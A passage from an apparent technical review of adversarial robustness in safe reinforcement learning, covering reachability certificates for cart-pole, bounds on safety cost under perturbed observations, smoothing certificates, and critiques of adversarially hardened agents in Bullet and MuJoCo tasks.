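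If the sets avoid $U$ for 100 steps, the certificate covers only those 100 steps. The sets may include states that the body can't reach, which weakens the certificate, but they must include every state it can reach.

Step 3 is the hard part for a neural network. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, explains that exact answers are possible for networks built from ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$, but that the problem is NP-complete and often takes too long to solve. Most methods therefore compute bounds instead. Interval bound propagation tracks only the lowest and highest values for each unit from layer to layer. CROWN, which is slower but usually gives tighter bounds, encloses the network's output between two linear functions of its input.

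### Where the bounds loosen

Replacing a bent function with straight lines reduces accuracy. If a ReLU unit's input $z$ lies between −1 and 1, the lowest straight line that stays above the unit's output passes through 0.5 at $z = 0$, where the true output is 0. If the input lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the error at $z = 0$ is only 0.05. Smaller input sets therefore give tighter bounds, so an analyst can split a large set into pieces, bound each piece and combine the results. Splitting this unit's range at zero removes the error.

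The computation needed for splitting grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Halving every dimension gives 16 pieces for a cart-pole's 4 numbers, 131,072 for the walker's 17 and more than $10^{104}$ for the humanoid's 348. Everett describes methods that split selectively. One runs random samples through the network, then stops refining any piece whose bounds already lie within the range of the sampled outputs.

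A worse loss occurs in step 4 if the analyst forgets that the action depends on the state. The earlier example of a body described by a single number shows this. Its lean grows by 20% per step, and its controller pushes back with nine-tenths of the reading. Suppose the body starts upright, a lean beyond 0.2 is unsafe, and the budget is 0.05.

| Step | Bound on the push | Bound on the lean, treating lean and push as independent | Bound on the lean, keeping them linked |
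|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.045 | ±0.045 | ±0.045 |
| 2 | ±0.086 | ±0.140 | ±0.059 |
| 3 | ±0.171 | ±0.338 | ±0.063 |

The bound never exceeds 0.065, however long the episode, if the calculation keeps the link between the body's lean and the controller's force. The loose calculation drops this link, and its proof fails at step 3. It includes cases where the body leans 0.14 to the right and the controller pushes it further right with a force of 0.17, which would require a false reading more than six times as large as the budget permits. Over ten steps, the loose calculation can certify only budgets below about 0.00015, a thousandth of the true threshold.

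Treating the state and the action as independent intervals is a particular problem for balancing, because a balancing controller works by cancelling the body's motion, and independent intervals ignore this. Everett notes that some published methods assume the controller could output its extreme values in every state. Keeping linear bounds on the policy, as CROWN does, preserves much of the link between state and action. Any remaining looseness in the bounds still compounds, because the set at one step is the input to the next.

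### A pole that provably stays near upright

Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, avoided this step-by-step growth by looking for a region that the system can never leave. Their certificate therefore covers an unlimited number of steps, even if the attacker alters the reading at every step.

The proof works by induction. Suppose all readings so far have stayed below some size $\bar y$. A network verification tool can then bound the policy's commands. If those commands and the attack together can't push the next reading above $\bar y$, then no later reading can exceed it either.

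Cart-pole needs one more idea, because the pole falls over without control. Wang and colleagues split the policy into a linear part, $K_0 y$, which stabilises the pole, and a remainder. In the simplest case, where the physics is known exactly, the condition becomes

$$\mathrm{abs}(\Phi_{yw})\,\bar w + \mathrm{abs}(\Phi_{yu})\,\bar u_0 \le \bar y .$$

Here $\bar w$ is the perturbation budget and $\bar u_0$ is the largest command the remainder can give for readings up to $\bar y$. Each $\mathrm{abs}(\Phi)$ sums the absolute effects that one unit of disturbance, from the attack ($w$) or the remainder ($u$), has on the reading over all later steps. The algorithm starts with $\bar y = 0$ and increases it until the condition holds or $\bar y$ exceeds the pole's permitted deviation. For a purely linear policy, the remainder is zero, and the same kind of sum gives the one-number body's threshold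 of about 0.156, which is an exact certificate.

The policy was a small ReLU network with 16 units in each hidden layer, trained with PPO on the Gym version of cart-pole rather than a MuJoCo one. Wang and colleagues had to change the reward to get a usable policy, because many networks that earned a perfect score in training became unstable when they ran for longer.

The certificate covers a narrow case in which the attacker could falsify only the pole's angle and the requirement limited only the true angle. The main comparison used linearised physics and a pole that starts perfectly upright and still. With a permitted deviation of 0.7 degrees, the method certified an attack budget of about 0.074 degrees. CartPole-v1 doesn't count the pole as fallen until it reaches 12 degrees.

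The published version, *Neural Network Control Policy Verification With Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2020), claims a result five times better than that of a traditional method based on a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the policy's output and the change in its input. The figure compares the sizes of the perturbations each method could certify, not numbers of falls. With deviation limited to 0.7 degrees, the new method certified a perturbation 5.3 times as large as the older one did. The ratio depends on that limit because the older method could never certify a perturbation above 0.014 degrees, however much deviation the evaluator allowed, while the two methods gave the same answer for smaller attacks.

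The comparison favored the older method, because Wang and colleagues estimated its Lipschitz constant by sampling, which can only underestimate it. The older method's figure was therefore not strictly a certificate.

In the same experiment, random testing underestimated the worst-case tilt by at least a factor of six. With a budget of 0.07 degrees, a million steps of random perturbation tilted the pole by at most 0.073 degrees. An attack designed from the system's impulse response, which pushes in time with the pole's natural oscillation, tilted it by 0.44 degrees in 50 seconds. The certificate proves that the tilt of the linearised system cannot exceed 0.7 degrees, so the worst case for that system lies between 0.44 and 0.7 degrees.

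Wang and colleagues also tried the method without the equations of motion. They fitted a linear model to short runs of the nonlinear simulator and estimated its error by refitting it to 100 resampled versions of the data. With 100 runs, the certified region was close to the one from the true linearised model. But the error bound from resampling only probably holds, so the guarantee is probable rather than certain.

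### Bounds on safety cost

Reachability analysis needs a model of the physics. Liu and colleagues derived bounds that need only a few numbers describing the agent and the task. Their first bound covers an attacker who falsifies a single reading, in state $s$:

$$\tilde V_c^{\pi,\nu}(s) - V_c^\pi(s) \;\le\; 2L\varepsilon\left(p_s C_m + \frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

On the left, $V_c^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted safety cost of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ without an attack, and $\tilde V_c^{\pi,\nu}(s)$ is the same cost when the adversary $\nu$ falsifies only that first reading. On the right, $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $C_m$ is the largest possible cost of one step. The term $p_s$ is the probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step if the agent takes the worst possible action. The constant $L$ measures how sharply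 the policy reacts to its readings. For two readings a distance $d$ apart, the policy's distributions over actions differ by at most $Ld$, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

The second bound covers an attack at every step, for an agent that meets its cost limit $\kappa$ when undisturbed:

$$V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}(\mu_0) \;\le\; \kappa + 2L\varepsilon C_m\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4\gamma L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(\max_s p_s + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

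Here $\pi\circ\nu$ is the policy acting on false readings, and $\mu_0$ is the distribution of starting states.

Take $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $C_m = 1$ and a worst entry probability of 1. The one-step bound is $0.1 \times (1 + 99) = 10$. For the whole episode, the increase is

$$0.1 \times (100 + 1980) \times (1 + 99) = 20{,}800 .$$

An agent that incurs the maximum cost of 1 at every step forever has a discounted cost of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so the bound of $\kappa + 20{,}800$ is uninformative. Even with a cost limit of zero, the bound drops below 100 only if $L\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0025, a twentieth of the value used here.

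Setting $L = 1$ is also optimistic. The linear cart-pole policy used earlier to explain the sign method changes its force by 27 newtons if every reading shifts by 1. If the policy adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 newtons to its commands, $L$ is about 22. Without noise, no finite $L$ exists, because two different forces count as completely different distributions however close they are.

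Liu and colleagues take the $p_s$ term as a sign that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. That is sensible advice, but the term barely affects the bound's value. If no action in any state could lead to an unsafe one, the true cost would be zero, yet the whole-episode bound would still be $\kappa + 20{,}592$. They call the bound tight because it shrinks to $\kappa$ when there is no attack, but that doesn't make it tight when there is one.

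They also point out that an agent is safe against every perturbation of a given size if it stays within its cost limit under the maximum-cost attack of that size. This is true by definition for the ideal attack, but not for the practical version, because the maximum-reward attack raised costs more on Bullet's Ant-Run task.

### Certificates from added noise

Averaging a network's output over many randomly perturbed copies of its input provably limits how fast the averaged output can change as the input changes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, applied this technique, called smoothing, to agents that choose from a short list of actions. They certified nine training methods on two Atari games, a highway-driving task and CartPole.

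Their first certificate covers a single action. For each action $a$, they average the network's estimate of future reward over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and rescale the result to $q_a$, between 0 and 1. The smoothed policy takes the best action, and no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right)$$

can change its choice, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two highest values and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.1$, values of 0.8 and 0.6 give a radius of 0.029. Values of 0.72 and 0.70 give 0.003. Near-ties of this kind are likely in balancing, because one wrong push on a steady pole is easy to correct. A small radius is therefore not a sign of danger.

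A large radius can imply safety, but only indirectly. If the simulator is deterministic and the attack's budget is below the radius at every step of an episode, the attack changes no action. The body then passes through the same states as it would without the attack, so a safe episode stays safe. This reasoning doesn't apply to a walker, because its torques are continuous and almost any change in the readings can change them slightly.

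Wu and colleagues' other certificates give a minimum return. One uses the average return of a policy that receives Gaussian noise at every step. For CartPole-v1 with 500 steps, $\sigma = 0.1$ and a budget of 0.01 per step, it guarantees only that an attack lowers the average by no more than 892, on a task where the maximum is 500. They acknowledge that this bound is loose and offer a better one for percentiles. The $p$-th percentile of return under attack is at least as high as the $p'$-th percentile under noise alone, with

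$$p' = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \varepsilon\sqrt{H}/\sigma\right),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps.

With the same numbers and $p = 50\%$, $p'$ is about 1.3%. So if the noisy agent fails in 1% of episodes without an attack, at least half of its attacked episodes must reach the full 500 steps. Guaranteeing this for 95% of attacked episodes would require the noisy agent to fail in no more than about 1 in 19,000 episodes without an attack. That would be very hard to achieve, because noise of 0.1 radians is nearly half the angle at which the episode ends. Less noise would make failures rarer but would shrink the certified budget in proportion. The proof also assumes that the perturbations for a whole episode form one fixed sequence, so an attacker who reacts to the noise as it occurs requires a separate argument.

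A guaranteed return rules out a fall here only because CartPole, unlike Gymnasium's walking tasks, pays for survival and nothing else.

Wu and colleagues' third method comes closer to a general safety proof. It lists the actions that an attacker could induce at each step, follows every resulting branch in a deterministic simulator and records the lowest return. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) uses a similar tree-based algorithm to check for unsafe states directly, and sets the certified budget to zero if the agent is unsafe even without an attack. The difficulty is the number of branches, since an attacker who can switch only 30 decisions between two actions may leave a billion episodes to check.

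### From cart-pole to walking bodies

No published certificate seems to rule out a fall under attack for any of MuJoCo's walking bodies. The largest balancing or locomotion task with a safety certificate appears to be cart-pole, a balancing task with four state variables.

Existing certificates for walking agents cover reward rather than the states an agent may reach. In *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023) trained policies for MuJoCo's hopper, walker, half-cheetah and ant and proved a lower bound on their expected reward under observation attacks. Their method, CAROL, learns a model of the physics and propagates intervals through the policy and the model, step by step.

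In one example, the state starts at 1 and the policy's action equals its reading of the state. Each step adds the action and random noise to the state, and the reward is the state plus the action. The expected reward over two steps is 6. If an attacker can shift each reading by up to 0.5, the intervals give a range of 4 to 8, which is exact. The intervals stay tight because this policy's action adds to the state, whereas a balancing controller's action would counteract it.

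CAROL computes bounds on every state variable at every step, so checking the walker's torso height against its limit would take little extra work. Yang and colleagues instead certify reward. Their guarantee also holds only with high probability, because the learned model may be wrong. If the model's error exceeds its assumed limit with probability $\delta_E$ at each step, the guaranteed reward over $T$ steps falls by a constant times $1-(1-\delta_E)^T$. For $\delta_E = 0.001$ and $T = 1000$, that factor is about 0.63.

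Recent tools handle systems with more dimensions, though not yet walking. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, combine CROWN with polynomial approximations of the physics and keep the linear link between states and actions. The calculation runs on graphics processors, fast enough to use while a robot is planning. They test it on quadrotors and robots that push objects, with up to 72 dimensions. The uncertainty lies in the state at the start of each plan, which is a weaker threat than a new false reading at every step. Where they use a learned model of the motion, the guarantee applies to that model, not to the real physics.

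The size of the policy may not be the main obstacle. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit for this kind of analysis at controllers with hundreds of neurons. Many PPO policies for MuJoCo are within it, with two hidden layers of 64 units. (For planners with millions of neurons, the same paper verifies a small controller that tracks the planner's output.)

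Time and contact with the ground make the reachable states harder to bound. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, reports that early attempts to combine networks with models of their environment often had large over-approximation errors. Gymnasium's walker takes 125 simulation steps per second, so if over-approximation widens the computed set of reachable states by 5% per step, the set is about 450 times too wide after one second. The physics also changes abruptly whenever a foot lands or lifts. Once the set contains both states in which a foot touches the ground and states in which it doesn't, the analyst must either follow the two cases separately, doubling the work each time, or enclose both in one larger set that may already include a fall.

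## Whether hardened agents stay out of unsafe states

Without certificates for walking bodies, researchers mostly try to train agents that perturbations harm less. They want a policy that reacts less to disturbances, but the agent may instead stay further from unsafe states or learn to cope with one particular attack. All three lead to few safety violations under attack, but a distance that is enough for one perturbation size may be too short for a larger one, and practice against one attack may not help against another.

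### Three training objectives

State-adversarial regularisation, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, penalises a policy for acting differently on two readings that lie close together. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \beta\; \mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)\right],$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. For a PPO policy with a fixed covariance, it is half the quantity that the maximal action difference attack maximises, so this method trains directly against that attack. In the version that Liu and colleagues used for constrained agents, the action at the true reading serves as a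 fixed target, and training moves only the action at the false reading towards it. The agent never acts on a false reading during training, so it never experiences the consequences. The penalty also treats a harmless change of action like a dangerous one.

For a body that has to balance, reacting less can be a mistake. Suppose the controller in the one-number example pushes back with a fraction $g$ of the reading instead of nine-tenths. For $g$ between 0.2 and 1.2, the largest false reading it can withstand at every step is

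$$\varepsilon^* = 0.2 - \frac{0.04}{g}.$$

This gives 0.156 for $g = 0.9$ and 0.12 for $g = 0.5$. At $g = 0.2$ the controller cannot withstand any attack, and below that the lean grows even with true readings. A penalty that halves this controller's response therefore makes the body easier to topple. Regularisation did seem to help in the small test by Zhang and colleagues in which a hardened ant never fell, so the best $\beta$ probably depends on the body.

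The second method trains the agent on attacked episodes. For a constrained agent, Liu and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_\pi V_r^{\pi\circ\nu} \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\pi\circ\nu} \le \kappa \quad \text{for every permitted attacker } \nu .$$

Nobody can train against every attacker, so they use either the maximum-cost or the maximum-reward attack and repeat these steps:

1. Run the current policy while the attacker falsifies its readings.
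2. Update the policy on these episodes with PPO-Lagrangian. The rewards and costs come from the true physical states.
3. Update the two critics that the attacker needs, and rebuild the attack for the new policy.
4. Increase the budget slightly, until it reaches its final value. A full-strength attack at the start could stop the agent from exploring.

Both the return and the cost in this objective come from attacked episodes, so it doesn't measure how well the agent performs with true readings. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy and a fixed attacker, repeated updates converge to a single answer, so the policy's values can be estimated reliably. Both the policy and the attacker keep changing during training, however, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the final agent is safe. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the attacker may take up to 200 gradient steps for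 each reading it falsifies.

The third method trains the agent against an opponent that applies forces to the body:

$$\max_{\pi_p}\,\min_{\pi_a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a^p_t, a^a_t)\right].$$

Here $\pi_p$ is the agent's policy and $\pi_a$ the opponent's, and their actions are $a^p_t$ and $a^a_t$. The two policies are usually trained in turns. The approach became popular after Pinto and colleagues published it in 2017 as robust adversarial reinforcement learning. The agent's sensor readings stay accurate, so it practices handling pushes but not false readings. As in the attacks on reward, the standard objective has no separate term for falls.

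### Hardened agents at their training budget

Liu and colleagues tested their hardened agents in Bullet, not MuJoCo, at the same budgets as in training, 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant. The table compares undefended agents with agents trained on episodes under the maximum-cost attack. Each method again had five training seeds and a cost limit of 5. "Clean return" is the return without an attack.

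| Task | Clean return, undefended → hardened | Cost under maximum-cost attack | Cost under maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 → 506 (−10%) | 184 → 0.0 | 184 → 0.02 |
| Drone-Run | 346 → 263 (−24%) | 79 → 3.0 | 79 → 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703 → 615 (−12%) | 66 → 2.2 | 121 → 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447 → 270 (−40%) | 39 → 1.4 | 89 → 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 → 310 (−56%) | 24 → 0.9 | 20 → 11.2 |
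| Ant-Circle | 187 → 122 (−35%) | 67 → 1.9 | 81 → 9.0 |

Training on attacked episodes greatly reduced safety violations in almost every case. Liu and colleagues say their agents kept high rewards in most tasks, but on the Circle tasks they lost from a third to more than half of their clean return.

Hardening doesn't always reduce return. When the group trained FOCOPS agents against the maximum-reward attack on Car-Circle, the cost under that attack fell from 49 to 0.8, while the return without an attack stayed at about 305. The undefended FOCOPS agents were already much more cautious than the PPO-Lagrangian agents, whose return was 447, so they may have had less return to lose.

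The last two columns compare an attack the agents had trained against with one they had not. Every hardened agent met the cost limit under its training attack. Under the unfamiliar maximum-reward attack, the average cost exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks. The agents had learned to withstand the practical maximum-cost attack, which is weaker than the true worst case. On Drone-Circle, the hardened drone earned a higher return under its training attack (394) than with true readings (310), although both figures varied widely between episodes.

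Agents trained against the maximum-reward attack transferred somewhat better. Under the maximum-cost attack, which they had not been trained against, they exceeded the limit on only two tasks, with costs of 6.8 and 5.7. Their worst result, a cost of 12.3 on Drone-Circle, came from the older maximal action difference attack. Liu and colleagues also tried mixtures of their two attacks and an attack that minimises reward, and the hardened agents stayed well within the limit. But all of these attacks use gradients through the policy to find a false reading, and most use the same kind of critics, so the agents could share a weakness that none of these tests reveals.

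Neither of the other training methods did as well under Liu and colleagues' attacks. Training with uniform noise reduced the Car-Run cost under uniform noise from 17 to 1, but the cost was still 184 under the maximum-cost attack. Regularisation against the largest change in action reduced the Car-Run cost under that attack to 14 but did not help on most other tasks. On Car-Circle, the regularised agent's cost was 126, about three times the undefended agent's.

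Liu and colleagues also tried regularising the policy with false readings from their own two attacks, but this often ruined the training. The maximum-reward attack searches for a nearby reading at which the policy would take a more rewarding action. The penalty then pushes the policy to act at that reading as it does at the true one, so the agent unlearns the more rewarding behaviour. On Drone-Run, the agent trained this way ended with a clean return of 0.3. Such an agent has no safety cost only because it does almost nothing, so Liu and colleagues rightly exclude it from their comparison.

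### A steadier car or a slower one?

Car-Run can distinguish a less sensitive policy from one that keeps a wider safety margin, because its reward is mainly the distance covered, so its return roughly measures speed. The "rise" below is how much the maximum-cost attack increased the return, calculated from Liu and colleagues' results.

| Training | Clean return | Return under attack | Rise | Cost under attack |
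|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 561 | 625 | 64 | 184 |
| Uniform noise | 557 | 584 | 26 | 184 |
| Regularised, largest action change | 534 | 567 | 32 | 14 |
| Regularised, maximum-cost readings | 552 | 568 | 16 | 3.3 |
| Regularised, maximum-reward readings | 549 | 568 | 20 | 26 |
| Attacked episodes, maximum cost | 506 | 553 | 47 | 0.0 |
| Attacked episodes, maximum reward | 498 | 549 | 52 | 0.02 |

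The cars trained on attacked episodes were the safest, even though the attack increased their speed by 47 and 52 points, more than that of any other hardened car. They stayed safe because they normally drove about 10% slower than the undefended car, and even under attack they didn't reach its normal speed. Noise training reduced the speed increase by more than half but left the car driving so close to the speed limit that its cost was unchanged.

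This result follows from the training objective, which rewards speed and enforces the cost limit in the same attacked episodes. The best strategy is therefore to move just below the speed limit while under attack. Without the attack, the same policy moves more slowly. The agent learns a margin that fits the training budget, and the objective does not reward a wider one.

By a rough calculation, the car trained against the maximum-cost attack would use up that margin at a budget of about 0.065, less than a third above the budget it trained with. The calculation uses the return at which costs in the table start to climb, about 568, and assumes that the attack's effect grows in proportion to the budget. A neural network's response isn't exactly proportional, but an agent with this kind of protection clearly needs testing above its training budget.

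A margin can also protect an agent without adversarial training. The cautious FOCOPS cars that Fan and colleagues tested had no violations at budgets up to 0.10, but their clean returns were 7% to 15% below that of the faster car. Driving 10% slower gives up little return and predictably protects against speeding. Walking more slowly doesn't protect a humanoid in the same way, because a fall doesn't depend on speed alone, and a slow gait may be harder to balance.

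### A different attack at a larger budget

Fan and colleagues used the attack built from 20 recorded episodes to test the hardened agents that Liu and colleagues had released. They too worked in Bullet. The table gives the average episode cost at a budget of 0.10.

| Training | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Attacked episodes, maximum reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
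| Attacked episodes, maximum cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Uniform noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Regularised, largest action change | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regularised, maximum-cost readings | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Regularised, maximum-reward readings | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded, almost no clean return |

These results reverse the earlier ranking. Agents trained on attacked episodes, which were the safest in Liu and colleagues' tests, now have high costs, while regularisation, which did poorly in those tests, appears to work. Fan and colleagues conclude that regularisation reduces the cost under attack and that adversarial training protects agents inconsistently. Several differences between the two tests make that conclusion less certain.

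First, the attack budget of 0.10 is twice what the cars trained with and four times what the drones trained with. If training protects the agents mostly against perturbations within the training budget, that protection should fail at about 0.10. High costs at 0.10 therefore don't contradict low costs at 0.025 or 0.05. Fan and colleagues also attacked the hardened agents at 0.05 and 0.20 but list their costs only at 0.10. The cost on Car-Circle at 0.05 would be the most useful for comparison, because the cars trained with that budget.

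Drone-Run has two further problems. Fan and colleagues ran 300-step episodes, while Liu and colleagues had trained and tested these drones for 100 steps, so the drones had three times as long to drift out of the corridor or gain speed. The undefended drone is also a misleading baseline, because the attack did less damage to it than uniform noise did. The higher costs of the adversarially trained drones, 108 and 210, therefore don't show that hardening made them less safe, because the attack may have worked better on them.

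Each cell of the table also comes from only one trained agent, so the fall from 97 to 65 on Car-Circle might be due to the training method or to the particular agents that Liu and colleagues released. On Drone-Circle, episodes that end early may again distort the costs.

The most impressive result, a cost of 0.8 on Car-Circle, is also the most doubtful. Under Liu and colleagues' maximum-cost attack, five agents with the same training had an average cost of 91, with a standard deviation of 17, at half the budget and with the same episode length. If that standard deviation covers all the episodes, none of the five agents had a cost near zero, because even one would have pushed it above 40. So unless the released agent differs from those five, it is probably vulnerable to an attack that Fan and colleagues didn't include in their test of hardened agents. Their own attack raised its cost only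 to 7.5 even with access to the agent's gradients, which suggests that the learned score, and not just the lack of access, misdirected the search.

The zero on Drone-Run probably has a simpler cause, which is that the drone flew slowly. Its clean return was 553, about half the undefended drone's 1137. If it flew at roughly half the speed, the attack would have had to double the drone's speed to break the limit. Liu and colleagues had measured a cost of 23 for this kind of agent at a quarter of the budget, so the protection may also vary between agents.

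Fan and colleagues also built the attack from recordings of undefended agents. This version caused more cost than random noise in 40 of 54 combinations of agent and budget. Against three of the nine agents trained on attacked or noisy episodes, it did more damage at every budget than an attack built from the agent's own recordings. Part of a hardened agent's apparent resistance may therefore depend on which recordings the attacker used.

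Fan and colleagues also tried to protect undefended agents by spoiling the recordings with noise or with episodes from a random policy. The effect was unpredictable. On Drone-Circle, the safety cost under attack fell in 14 of 15 conditions, to between 15% and 70% of its former level. On Drone-Run, at budgets up to 0.10, it rose 2.4-fold to 25-fold, perhaps because the original attack was so weak there. Spoiling the recordings also makes them less useful to people who want to learn from them. On Drone-Circle, the return of a policy that imitated them fell from 740 to at most 387.

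### A MuJoCo method that measures safety

Safety under disturbance is the direct subject of Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, who train walking and running bodies in MuJoCo against an opponent that disturbs the physics. A Lagrangian agent can trade safety for reward, because it gives each violation a price. Their method, JointSAC, instead limits the value of any action by how safe its future is:

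$$Q = (1-\gamma)\min\{r, g\} + \gamma \min\left\{\, r + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'}\min_{d'} Q(s',a',d')\Big],\; Q^{\phi} \right\}.$$

The margin $g$ is negative in an unsafe state and zero or positive elsewhere, and $d'$ is the opponent's next disturbance. The safety critic $Q^\phi$ estimates the smallest future margin under the current policy, with some discounting. An action has a low value if that estimate is well below zero, however much reward would follow, but the agent can concentrate on reward when the estimate is high.

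The formula compares a margin with a sum of rewards, which have different units, so Rao and colleagues multiply the margin by a large factor $K$. Their theory requires $K$ to be at least 1010 when rewards are at most 1 per step, $\gamma = 0.99$, and the safe policy that comes closest to the boundary has a worst-case margin of 0.1. If $K$ is too small, a safe policy near the boundary can lose value, and training may favour a more cautious one. Under further assumptions, they prove that the learned policy stays in the safe set against every permitted disturbance. The proof covers finite sets of states, actions and disturbances, and they acknowledge that it doesn't hold when neural networks approximate the values.

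The experiments compare JointSAC with several other methods, each with five training seeds and 300 episodes per seed. SAC, or soft actor-critic, is another common training algorithm. The table gives return, then cost, for JointSAC and two Lagrangian methods. The last four tasks have speed limits.

| Task | JointSAC | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum-v4 | 999 / 0.00 | 506 / 0.60 | 1000 / 0.00 |
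| Hopper-v4 | 3267 / 0.03 | 1074 / 0.97 | 755 / 0.40 |
| Walker2d-v4 | 2870 / 0.00 | 3963 / 0.25 | 701 / 0.27 |
| Ant, speed limit | 941 / 0.00 | 63 / 1.03 | 582 / 0.97 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 2238 / 0.00 | 2296 / 0.36 | 1687 / 0.47 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1329 / 0.02 | 1274 / 4.11 | 1027 / 0.00 |
| Walker, speed limit | 2057 / 0.02 | 1178 / 1.52 | 433 / 0.60 |

No cost on the first three tasks exceeds 1, which suggests that a cost of 1 marks the fall that ends an episode. If so, the JointSAC walker fell in at most 7 of 1500 disturbed episodes, while the PPO-Lagrangian walker fell in about a quarter but earned 38% more reward. The hopper's average cost of 0.03 may be due to one weak agent. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.08, which is about what would result if one agent fell in 17% of its episodes and the other four never fell.

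Low speeds could explain much of the result on the speed-limited tasks. If episodes ran for the full 1000 steps, and ignoring penalties, the JointSAC walker averaged about 1.1 m/s under a limit of 2.34 m/s, and the hopper about 0.3 m/s under a limit of 0.74 m/s. The half-cheetah came closer, at about 70% of its limit. The ant probably hardly moved, because its return of 941 is slightly less than a motionless ant would earn from its survival bonus, though penalties for effort make its speed harder to infer.

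On the pendulum task, the disturbance may have been too weak. SAC-Lagrangian kept the pole up in every episode, so JointSAC could not do better. For the other tasks, the comparison lists results only under disturbance, so a low return may mean either that the disturbance was effective or that the agent had never learned to walk properly. The comparison also omits the size of the disturbances and whether each agent faced a new opponent or the one it had trained against, which may be easier to withstand.

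The opponent here acts on the physics, and the agent always sees the true state. Even a perfect score therefore would not show that JointSAC can withstand the false readings that defeated the constrained agents in Bullet.

### An opponent that holds back near a fall

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, address a practical problem with opponents that apply forces. (They are a different team from the one behind *CROP*.) A strong opponent keeps knocking the agent over, so the agent spends much of its training on the ground and learns little about walking. Their method, RACER, gives the opponent the reward

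$$r_a = -\left(r_p + R(s)\right), \qquad R(s) = \sum_i \beta_i R_i(s_i),$$

where $r_p$ is the agent's reward and each $R_i$ measures how far one physical quantity has passed a threshold. For torso height, for example, $R_i$ is zero above the threshold and grows as the torso drops below it. Suppose the threshold is 1 m and the weight $\beta_i$ is 2. Pushing the torso from 0.8 to 0.7 m then costs the opponent 0.2, so the push is worthwhile only if it takes more than 0.2 from the agent's reward. RACER also penalises disagreement between the agent's two critics, which tends to grow under attack and makes their value estimates too low.

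Wu and colleagues tested agents on four Control Suite tasks in MuJoCo. On Walker-Run, training with an opponent that attacked less strongly in risky states gave higher returns than training with one that attacked more strongly there. They also froze each trained agent and trained a new opponent against it, which is a better test than reusing the one from training.

| Task | RACER | QARL | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
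| Walker-Run | 300 ± 47 | 254 ± 47 | 258 ± 50 |
| Hopper-Stand | 190 ± 191 | 145 ± 196 | 153 ± 112 |
| Cheetah-Run | 310 ± 27 | 293 ± 42 | 268 ± 52 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498.5 ± 0.3 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |

RARL is Pinto and colleagues' original method, and QARL is a later version that makes the opponent stronger in stages. RACER has the highest average on all four tasks, but with five seeds the differences are uncertain. On Walker-Run it leads QARL by 46 points, with a standard error of about 30. On Hopper-Stand the spread is as large as the average, so some agents probably hardly stood at all. Wu and colleagues also report scores for an ordinary SAC agent, but these come from runs without an opponent, so we can't use them to measure how much hardening helped.

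All of these results measure return. In the Control Suite, a walker that falls and gets up may earn as much return as one that stays upright but runs slowly. RACER's training objective uses thresholds on height and posture, but its final evaluation does not, although they could have been used to count unsafe states.

Wu and colleagues plot the walker's physical states during training, and with RACER these cluster around an upright posture and a steady speed. But the opponent in that plot has an incentive to keep the walker upright, so the plot can't show how the walker would cope with an opponent that has no such incentive. An opponent that holds back may also give the agent less practice at recovering when it is already close to falling. An evaluator could test this by starting trained agents from low or tilted postures, applying the same pushes to agents trained with and without the risk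 term, and counting how many stay up.

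## Trials on physical robots

Almost every failure described so far happened in a simulator, where an attacker can run the same robot thousands of times without damaging anything. Trials on physical robots are smaller. They test whether an attack can make a physical robot unsafe, and whether a failure found in simulation also happens on the real machine.

### A wheeled robot driven off its track

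Fan and colleagues tested their demonstration-based attack on a ROSMASTER R2, a small wheeled robot that drives around an indoor track. They trained its policy on the robot itself with PPO-Lagrangian. A frozen network compresses each camera image into 128 numbers, which the policy receives along with the measured forward speed and turning rate.

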